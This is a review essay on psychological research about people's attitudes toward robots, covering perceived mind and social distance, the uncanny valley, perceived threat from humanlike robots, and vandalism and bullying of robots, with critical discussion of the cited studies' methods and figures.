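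De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, came closer to a causal test by randomly assigning 200 people to watch a video in which a professor argued either that robots could have conscious minds or that they couldn't. Participants then wrote about why the arguments were likely to be true, saw a picture of Erica, a humanoid robot, and answered questions on scales from 0 to 10.

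| Average answer (0–10) | "No mind" video | "Mind" video |
|---|---|---|
| Robots could eventually have conscious minds | 3.02 | 6.36 |
| Comfort in a shop with such a robot on the staff | 3.88 | 5.11 |
| Comfort in a restaurant with such a robot on the staff | 3.71 | 5.19 |
| Interest in the robot as a social companion | 1.87 | 3.50 |

Of the four questions, the one about interest in a social companion is the closest to relational distance, and it shows a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. All four differences are statistically significant. People found the "no mind" video more convincing than the "mind" video, so the result isn't due to the "mind" video being more persuasive.

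Every group watched a video, so the "mind" video may have made people warmer towards robots, or the other one may have put them off. The writing task also made it fairly clear which opinion the researchers wanted, and people who have just argued that robots can be conscious may feel obliged to be friendly to a robot they are then asked about. The videos were about what robots could become, and De Freitas and colleagues didn't ask whether people thought Erica was conscious. Even after the "mind" video, average interest in her as a companion was well below the midpoint of the scale.

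Still, this is better evidence than Banks's path that beliefs about robot minds affect how close people want robots to be, because it comes from random assignment. Both point towards less distance.

### The same face with a different label

In other experiments, De Freitas and colleagues showed people a photograph of a woman and told some of them that she was an advanced robot. Both groups saw the same person, so humanlike form can't explain differences between their ratings. In one experiment of 301 people, comfort with shopping at a pharmacy averaged 9.11 out of 10 when the woman on the staff was human and 5.35 when she was said to be a robot. Ratings of her consciousness and soul fell from 8.60 to 1.68. A third group saw a real robot and rated it 3.92 for comfort and 0.90 for consciousness and soul.

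Across all three groups, seeing more consciousness and soul was strongly correlated with being more comfortable (r = 0.63). But most of that correlation comes from the large difference between the human and the robots. Among people who rated one of the two robots, the correlation was only 0.18, which explains about 3% of the variation in comfort. So how much mind people see in a robot only weakly predicts whether they would shop where it works.

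Perceived mind may matter more for friendship with a robot than for comfort with one in a pharmacy. The weak correlation also suggests that trust and morality may account for much of the link between Banks's combined score and social distance.

The label's effect was 1.52 standard deviations in the pharmacy experiment, 0.69 in the health shop experiment and 0.30 in the only one of the three that the researchers had preregistered. The two later experiments used a different outcome measure, which combined comfort with questions such as whether people would visit the shop, but the smallest figure is probably the safest estimate.

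That preregistered experiment also measured attributed moral status. Two days earlier, participants had completed a questionnaire about *anti-robot speciesism*, the tendency to treat robots worse because they aren't human. It included the statement "Morally, robots will always count for less than humans". Of the 610 people in the final sample, about 65% scored above 4.4 on the questionnaire's scale. Among them, the robot label lowered ratings of the shop by 1.27 points, while it made no detectable difference among the rest.

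This is some of the most direct evidence that the moral status people grant robots relates to how willing they are to deal with one. The evidence is limited because the study did not manipulate people's views on robots' moral status, and those views may be related to a general dislike of technology. The pattern did not appear in another group, who thought the woman was human when they rated her and then learned that she was a robot. Whatever their score on the questionnaire, they gave the shop about the same average rating as people who had known from the start (5.53 versus 5.67).

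De Freitas and colleagues interpret the label's effects as bias in favour of one's own species. They told participants in the health shop experiment that such robots would be indistinguishable from humans "in every way", so denying them consciousness looks like prejudice. But the description covered how the robots look, move, talk and work, and a person could believe all of it and still reasonably doubt that the robots feel anything.

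### Meeting the robot in person

Videos and photographs leave out much of what it is like to stand near a robot. Banks therefore repeated her second study in a laboratory, where 42 students met either Ray or the woman. The results were so different that she abandoned the planned analysis.

| | Video: robot | Video: woman | In person: robot | In person: woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of the combined score (omega) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
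| Preferred distance (1–6) | 3.40 | 2.75 | 3.28 | 3.18 |

The four ratings had an omega of 0.56, too low to treat them as one score, and no two of them correlated significantly for the robot. Many participants thought the robot had a mind or could be moral but firmly denied that it could feel pain. This position is sensible and matches the division between agency and experience. The robot magazine, which Banks had printed in black and white, no longer had any effect.

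The heuristic may still hold in person, because the groups were small. With about 21 people per group, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.43 to be significant, and some correlations in the video study were lower. If omega behaves like the better-known alpha coefficient, the 95% confidence interval around an omega of 0.56 runs from about 0.15 to 0.80, which just reaches the value from the video study.

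The difference in distance between robot and woman also shrank, from 0.65 to 0.10 points, mostly because people kept the woman further away. The interval around the 0.10 estimate, roughly −0.5 to 0.7, includes 0.65. Participants found the woman awkward and unemotional, presumably because she was imitating a robot. The students also differed from the online participants in that two-thirds of them were studying information science.

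In person, preferred physical distance was less closely related to relational and conversational distance than those two were to each other, which fits the other evidence on social distance. Participants often found Ray's hissing air-driven muscles and darting eyes unsettling, and these may affect where people want to stand more than whether they want to chat.

Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020), in *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, found a similar contrast for perceived mind alone. In an online experiment, 77 people saw a picture of a Nao robot with a text that made it sound more or less mindful. In a second experiment, 62 people watched videos in which the Nao either waved, nodded and said "we", or played a puzzle game without such social behaviour. The more mindful description and the social behaviour each raised perceived mind by about 0.8 standard deviations.

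The researchers then combined both manipulations in a live experiment, in which 99 students played the game with the robot. Neither manipulation had a significant effect on perceived mind, and moral concern for the robot barely changed. Wallkötter and colleagues tentatively suggest that a paragraph of text or a few gestures make less difference with a live robot because it gives people so many other cues.

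Both manipulations raised perceived mind slightly in the live experiment, by about 0.24 standard deviations each. The effects are likely smaller in person than online, but these experiments don't establish that, because the online and live results did not differ significantly (p = 0.069 for the description and 0.107 for the behaviour). The online samples may also have been unusual, since 170 of the 232 people who completed the video survey failed an attention check.

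This uncertainty applies to much of the research on robots and social distance. Yang and colleagues, for example, measured how willing participants were to be near robots they had seen only on a screen.

### What people do with the robot

Banks, Koban and Chauveau (2021), in *Forms and Frames*, gave 117 students five minutes alone with the robot Ray, which a hidden operator controlled. Some had a friendly conversation with it about triangle-shaped things in their lives, some worked with it to find triangles in photographs, and some played a computer game in which they steered triangles past obstacles. The researchers scored distance from 0 to 6, with *lower* scores meaning more distance.

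| | Conversation | Task | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort with being physically near Ray (0–6) | 3.40 | 4.16 | 4.08 |
| Willingness to meet Ray again for a game (1–7) | 4.85 | 5.55 | 5.79 |
| Said they trusted Ray | 45% | 71% | 58% |

Students who had worked or played with Ray were more comfortable near it than those who had talked to it. The groups did not differ significantly in relational or conversational distance, and the difference in trust narrowly missed significance (p = 0.070). Banks and colleagues suggest that working on a task fits people's idea of what robots are for, while a conversation raises expectations that the robot can't meet.

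Ratings of Ray's mental capacities and morality didn't differ detectably between the three activities, so something other than perceived mind seems to have changed how close people were willing to be. It may have been the awkwardness of the conversation, in which Ray asked students to think about their favourite triangle. A chat on a topic people care about could have had a different effect.

In all three groups, students most often said the session had felt like completing a task. When Banks and colleagues regrouped them by what they thought they had been doing, the difference in distance was no longer significant.

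### Contact with an outsider

If people keep robots at a distance partly because they see them as outsiders, the methods that reduce prejudice between human groups might also reduce prejudice against robots. Intergroup contact theory holds that structured contact with members of another group can reduce negative feelings towards that group. Haggadone, Banks and Koban (2021) extended the theory to machines in *Of robots and robotkind*.

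In the pilot experiment *My robot friend*, 15 students talked with a robot, taking turns to reveal things about themselves, a procedure psychologists use to create quick friendships between strangers. Another 13 students had no interaction with the robot. Those who had talked with it felt more positive emotions towards robots and saw them as warmer and more similar to humans. The result is preliminary because the sample was so small. Since the comparison group had no contact with the robot, the experiment also can't show whether the personal conversation mattered or whether just meeting a robot was enough.

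Contact can also be second-hand. *The effect of direct and extended contact on attitudes towards social robots* (Sarda Gou, Webb and Prescott, 2021) compared people who met a robot with people who watched a video that a friend had recorded after meeting it. Meeting the robot changed both people's stated attitudes and their implicit attitudes, which researchers infer indirectly, while the video changed only the implicit ones. Social distance questionnaires rely on stated attitudes, so they could miss an effect like the video's.

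People's feelings about a robot may matter as much here as their beliefs about its mind. Pauketat and Anthis cite work by Eliot Smith and colleagues in which positive emotions towards robots predicted people's willingness to interact with them, as positive emotions also do between human groups.

Touch seems able to make people feel closer to a robot without much changing how they see its mind. *Mapping Embodied Affective Touch Strategies on a Humanoid Robot* (2026) reports that people felt closer to a humanoid robot after touching it, but their ratings of its agency and communality (roughly, its warmth towards others) didn't change significantly. Neither rating covers experience, the capacity to feel things such as pain or pleasure, so people may still have come to attribute more of it to the robot. Comparing answers from before and after the session also can't separate the effect of touch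 from that of getting used to the robot.

Of the 30 people whose answers the researchers could match, 9 changed how they saw their relationship to the robot. Most of these moved towards calling it a friend, and two who had first described it as a colleague or student later called it a relative. People who still saw it as a stranger were much less comfortable touching it. Seeing it as a stranger may have made them uncomfortable, or it may have stayed a stranger because they disliked touching it.

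## Eeriness, threat and hostility toward humanlike robots

Believing that robots could have minds seems to make people a little more comfortable around them, but a robot that looks human or seems to feel can also put people off. In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, until they look almost human. At that point, he suggested, people feel uneasy and their liking drops sharply, recovering only for robots that are very hard to tell from a person. Mori called this dip the *uncanny valley* and expected it to be deeper for robots that move.

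### The shape of the curve

Researchers need to test robots from the whole range of human likeness to find an uncanny valley. Suppose people rate the likeability of five robots, ordered from plainly mechanical to indistinguishable from a person, as 2, 3, 4, 2 and 5. Researchers who tested only the first three would find that people prefer more humanlike robots, and those who tested only the third and fourth would find the opposite, so both groups would miss the valley.

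Grundke, Stein and Appel (2022), in *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots by Depicting Them in Harmful Situations*, summarise research on the uncanny valley. Studies that blend pictures of robots and people can cover the full range of human likeness, and they have found a valley, but critics doubt that reactions to these blends carry over to real robots. A 2022 review and meta-analysis by Martina Mara and her co-workers found that experiments with realistic robots included none that scored high on human likeness, so pooling their results can't show how people react to such robots.

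Grundke and colleagues conclude that evaluations fall as robots become very humanlike, and that only the later recovery is in doubt. That seems too confident, because experiments without highly humanlike robots can't establish the fall either. Some researchers have proposed an "uncanny cliff", in which liking drops and never recovers. Studies of current robots can't show whether this or the uncanny valley, in which liking does recover, is right.

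### Mismatched features

One explanation for the unease is *perceptual mismatch*, in which some of a robot's features seem more human than others. An android with realistic skin leads people to expect human movement, so they are disturbed when it moves stiffly. Müller, Gao and colleagues (2021) describe this in *I, Robot* in terms of *prediction error*, the gap between what the brain expects to perceive and what it perceives.

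If inconsistent features make a robot eerie, then a boxy robot that moves like a machine shouldn't be eerie, and neither should a perfect android. Karl MacDorman and Debaleena Chattopadhyay reported in 2016 that making human realism less consistent increased the uncanny effect, while making something harder to categorise did not. So people may tolerate not knowing whether they are looking at a person or a machine, as long as the features are consistent.

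### Machines that seem to feel

Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposed that humanlike robots are unnerving because their looks suggest a capacity for experience. People expect machines to act but not to feel, so a machine that seems to feel violates a basic expectation. Unlike the perceptual mismatch account, this theory predicts that a machine with no humanlike features should also be unnerving if people think it can feel.

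For their first experiment, they recruited 120 people in subway stations and campus dining halls. Each person watched a 12-second video of Kaspar, a robot with a lifelike face. Some saw the face, and others saw only the wiring at the back. People then rated how uneasy, unnerved and "creeped out" they felt on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who saw the face averaged 1.77, compared with 1.32 for those who saw the wiring. They also credited Kaspar with more experience (1.71 versus 1.30), but not with more agency.

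Gray and Wegner present this as support for the uncanny valley, but two views of one robot can't show a curve. Perceived experience explains only part of the difference in unease, at most about a third by a rough calculation from the published figures. People may have disliked Kaspar's face for other reasons.

The other two experiments tested the idea more directly. In one, 45 people read about a supercomputer that was either ordinary except for its power, able to plan and control itself, or able to feel "hunger, fear and other emotions". In the other, 44 people read about a man who was either normal, unable to plan, or unable to feel.

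| Average unease (1–5) | Ordinary | Agency changed | Experience changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer (capacity added) | 1.22 | 1.36 | 3.27 |
| Man (capacity removed) | 1.88 | 1.98 | 2.88 |

Changing agency made almost no difference, while changing experience caused unease in both cases. The computer had no face or body, so mismatched features can't explain the result. However, the researchers' examples of experience were hunger and fear, and a powerful computer that is hungry and afraid might be alarming for reasons other than violated expectations. A computer that feels joy and affection would be a useful comparison.

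A further check by Gray and Wegner doesn't fit the theory well. They asked 28 people how well agency and experience describe typical humans and computers. People thought both were much more typical of humans, by about the same margin. If unease came from violating these reported expectations, a computer with agency should have been roughly as unsettling as one with feelings. They suggest that people's deeper expectations centre on experience, but they didn't measure those deeper expectations separately.

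They also accept that the uncanny valley has several causes, and note that monkeys show it too. Monkeys probably don't consider whether a face has feelings, so the effect must have a more perceptual cause at least some of the time.

### The uncanny valley of mind

Researchers call the aversion to machines with humanlike minds the *uncanny valley of mind*. Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) tested it in four online experiments with written descriptions of new robots. People rated a robot described as able to feel as eerier than one that could plan and control itself, and rated the planning robot as eerier than a simple tool. In one experiment, the gap between the feeling robot and the tool was 1.05 standard deviations, which is large. Describing the robot as a nursing robot reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

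The effect disappeared when people saw a real robot on screen. Grundke and colleagues told some people that Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, could think and feel, and told others that it was only a tool. In their first experiment, with 559 people, the description made no difference to how much people liked the robot. In the second, with 396, people liked it slightly more when it was described as thinking and feeling (3.61 versus 3.38 on a five-point scale). The descriptions did change how people saw the robot, since a separate group attributed far more mind to the version that could think and feel.

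The conflict may arise partly because Grundke and colleagues asked about liking rather than eeriness, and a person can like something eerie. Atlas also has no face, and the videos mostly showed it walking and handling boxes, whereas readers of a written description can imagine any robot, including a frightening one. The uncanny valley of mind may therefore be partly a reaction to imagined robots.

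In other research, people rated humans and robots in various social situations. How eerie the robots seemed was most strongly linked to how useless they seemed, perhaps because people who can't see what a robot is for wonder why it is there.

If people are unsettled by machines that can feel, then the capacity to feel, which might give a robot moral status, could also make them want less to do with it.

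### Two kinds of threat

Eeriness is a feeling about a particular robot. People can also see robots as a threat, and psychologists distinguish two kinds. A *realistic threat* endangers jobs, safety or resources. A threat to *distinctiveness* challenges the sense that humans are a separate and special kind of being. A robot arm in a car factory may threaten a welder's job without making anybody doubt what it means to be human. An android that greets museum visitors might raise that doubt even if it doesn't threaten anyone's job.

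Müller and colleagues studied mainly the threat to distinctiveness. In three studies, 182 students in total, most of them women of about 19, looked at pictures of four mechanical robots, four humanoids and four androids that were hard to tell from people. They rated each robot from 1 to 7 on three scales:

- humanlike appearance, with items such as "I could easily mistake the robot for a real person"
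- threat to distinctiveness, for instance whether the robot made them ask themselves how robots and humans differ
- damage to humans and human identity, for instance whether it could damage relations between people

Students expected more damage from the more humanlike types of robot, and the greater blurring of the line between humans and machines by these robots statistically accounted for the difference. Appearance accounted for the blurring in eight of the nine comparisons between robot types, all except mechanical robots versus humanoids in the third study, which used new pictures.

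Some of this follows from the wording. The first two scales overlap because a student who could mistake a robot for a person will almost inevitably have some trouble saying how the two differ. The third scale is also a weak measure of danger in the ordinary sense. Although the paper's title refers to the "perceived danger of robots", students who gave high ratings may have been worried about human relationships rather than injury or unemployment.

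The second and third studies also examined perceived mind, whose role was much less consistent. Agency or experience helped account for the blurring in only four of twelve comparisons. But students who saw more mind in a robot tended to expect more damage from it. All twelve correlations were positive, ranging from 0.13 to 0.49 and averaging about 0.27, so perceived mind typically explained roughly 7% of the variation in expected damage. Only two would remain significant after a simple correction for running six tests in each study.

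The link between agency and damage was strongest for mechanical robots in one study and for androids in the next, so it is too early to explain why one type of robot is special. The correlations could also partly reflect participants' habit of giving everything high ratings. Müller and colleagues conclude that a humanlike mind is less threatening than a humanlike body. But students who saw only photographs had little reason to believe that any of the robots had a mind, so the comparison was hardly fair.

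Autonomy may produce both kinds of threat. Jakub Złotowski, Kumar Yogeeswaran and Christoph Bartneck concluded in 2017 that autonomous robots threaten people's safety and resources as well as human identity and uniqueness. This is compatible with Gray and Wegner's finding that a computer with self-control barely unsettled anyone, because a machine can worry people without being creepy. A robot that acts on its own plans raises the question of who controls it, however ordinary it looks, and making it less eerie wouldn't answer that question.

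### Attacks and the motives behind them

Some people seem to act on their hostility. *Rage against robots* (Oravec, 2023) describes eight kinds of attack on robots, including physical damage, insults, hacking, deliberate neglect, tricking delivery robots into dangerous traffic, and staging attacks for online videos.

She also distinguishes attackers by how they see the robot. Some treat it as *property* and attack it because of who owns it. Others treat it as a *personage* and attack it for its humanlike features or its intelligence, for example by smearing it with filth to humiliate it. Still others blame it for lost jobs. Anger at the robot is therefore different from anger at the company behind it, though both can lead to the same kind of attack.

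The best-known incidents rarely show which kind of anger was involved, or whether there was any:

- A security robot called Knightscope K5 patrolled a car park in Hayward, California, every day for ten months. In August 2019 a stranger knocked it down and kicked it repeatedly.
- Passers-by often kick delivery robots, and some try to tear off the flags on their antennas.
- Vandals have damaged driverless cars operated by Waymo and Cruise, as Popular Science reports.
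- In January 2023 a young woman on a night out in Brisbane kicked a robot dog called Stampy in the head.

Sparrow (2023), in *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?*, is somewhat sympathetic to the woman in the last case. He suggests that hostility toward robots may be a sign of healthy democracy when governments and companies use them to watch and police people. On this view, the real target is whoever sent the robot. This is a reasonable account of why people might kick robots, but it doesn't establish why this woman did. She may have been startled or showing off to friends.

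A person who damages a driverless car could be angry about surveillance, traffic or lost taxi work, but could also be drunk or just as willing to wreck a parked van. As Popular Science points out, people were attacking parking meters and shaking vending machines long before modern robots, so aggression towards a machine doesn't require any belief about its mind.

Researchers could separate anger at a company from dislike of robots by looking at what else people attack. Somebody who is angry at a delivery company should be about as hostile to its vans with human drivers, and should leave another company's robots alone. Somebody who dislikes robots should be hostile to any company's robots, but not to the vans. Attackers' statements would also help, although people who are caught have reasons to claim a respectable motive.

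The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, are a useful comparison because historians know something of their aims. They were skilled machine operators who objected to particular changes in their trade, and presumably didn't think the machines had wronged them. More recently, researchers heard about workers in Britain who stood in robots' way or committed minor sabotage. Such behavior looks more like a dispute with an employer than hatred of robots.

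Oravec argues for describing some attacks on robots as "hate crimes" or "hate incidents", because the label draws attention to hostility toward robots in general. But a hate crime is defined by its motive, which most reports leave out. Using the label before the motive is known risks counting a protest against a company, or a drunk person kicking a robot, as evidence of prejudice against machines.

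It's also unclear whether attacks per robot are increasing. Oravec writes that attacks are increasing but acknowledges that nobody seems to have counted them. Suppose a city has 100 delivery robots and 5 attacks one year, and 1,000 robots and 30 attacks a few years later. Newspapers would report six times as many attacks, even though the risk to each robot fell from 5% to 3%. K5's ten months of patrols without incident also received far less attention than the night someone knocked it over.

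In 2025, "clanker", an insult for battle droids in *Star Wars*, spread on social media as a slur for robots and AI systems. Using a slur resembles prejudice more closely than a single act of vandalism does, because a slur applies to a whole category. But many people use "clanker" as a joke, and others use it to complain about companies that replace staff with software. To find out whether people who use the word are more hostile toward robots, researchers would have to compare their attitudes with those of people who don't use it.

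### Who bullies robots

Nishiwaki and colleagues (2024) note in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* that children were mostly responsible for abusing robots in public in some studies, while other researchers saw adults do it too. Children abused a humanoid called Robovie in a Japanese shopping mall even though, in interviews, most said it was more like a human than a machine, and about half thought it could perceive its surroundings.

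This makes some sense if the children were bullying the robot rather than vandalising it. A bully wants to intimidate or humiliate, which requires a victim who can notice. So seeing a mind in a robot could protect it by making cruelty seem worse, but it could also encourage abuse by making cruelty more rewarding.

In *Mindless Robots get Bullied*, Keijsers and Bartneck (2018) had participants talk to virtual robots and measured how aggressively they answered. The less mind participants attributed to a robot, the more they abused it, but seeing it as humanlike didn't predict abuse. The researchers also tried to make some participants feel powerful, since powerful people tend to dehumanise others. These participants didn't attribute less mind to the robot, and they actually directed less abuse at the less humanlike robot.

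The link between mind and abuse is a correlation, so people may also have played down the robot's mind to excuse what they had said to it. A later experiment suggests that the link can reverse. Participants taught a robot and restricted its energy supply whenever it gave a wrong answer. Those who saw more mind in the robot punished it less, except in the group that researchers had reminded of the threat from robots, where those who saw more mind punished it more. If that result holds up, seeing a mind in a robot makes people kinder to it only when they don't feel threatened by it.

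People's principles also poorly predict how they treat a robot. In another experiment, 67 people spent ten minutes with Vector, a robot small enough to hold in one hand. Some had read that Vector could think and feel, and others had read that it couldn't. The first group condemned mistreating it more (3.98 versus 3.57 out of 5), but they were no less likely to choose a condescending review to display beside Vector in public.

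Oddly, people who condemned mistreatment more strongly were more likely to choose a condescending review, which the researchers treat as humiliating the robot. Each extra point of condemnation went with roughly triple the odds of choosing one, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.45 to 7.73. But the condescending reviews were positive about Vector overall, and people often talk down to things they find cute. Fondness could have led people both to choose a condescending review and to object to anyone shaking the robot.

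### Keeping away from a robot and objecting to its abuse

A person can want nothing to do with a robot and still be angry at someone who beats it. Many people wouldn't have a rat in the house but would be appalled to see a boy torture one. These attitudes are compatible because wanting distance is a preference about one's own life, while objecting to abuse is a judgement about someone else's behaviour. They conflict only if disliking something means thinking others may treat it however they want.

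People can also feel more empathy for a robot without liking it more. In the second experiment by Grundke and colleagues, people who watched a man harass Atlas and knock it down felt more empathy for the robot than people who watched it work (2.55 versus 2.23 out of 5), but they didn't like it any better (3.42 versus 3.56).

People also keep their distance for reasons unrelated to moral status. Suppose 100 people refuse to have an android in their home. Forty find it creepy, 30 worry about their safety, 20 don't trust the manufacturer with recordings from its cameras, and 10 think it's an object that deserves no consideration and doesn't belong in a family. All 100 get the same distance score, but only the last 10 have expressed a view about its moral status. If the manufacturer removed the cameras, average distance might fall without anyone thinking the robot deserved better treatment.

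The threat to distinctiveness could connect distance to moral status. People who feel that androids blur the line between humans and machines may want to redraw it by insisting that robots will always count for less. The same worry would then lead them both to keep their distance and to deny robots moral status. Müller and colleagues didn't ask about moral status, so they couldn't test this. Researchers could test it by asking people why they want distance and, separately, whether someone who beat an android for fun would be wronging it.
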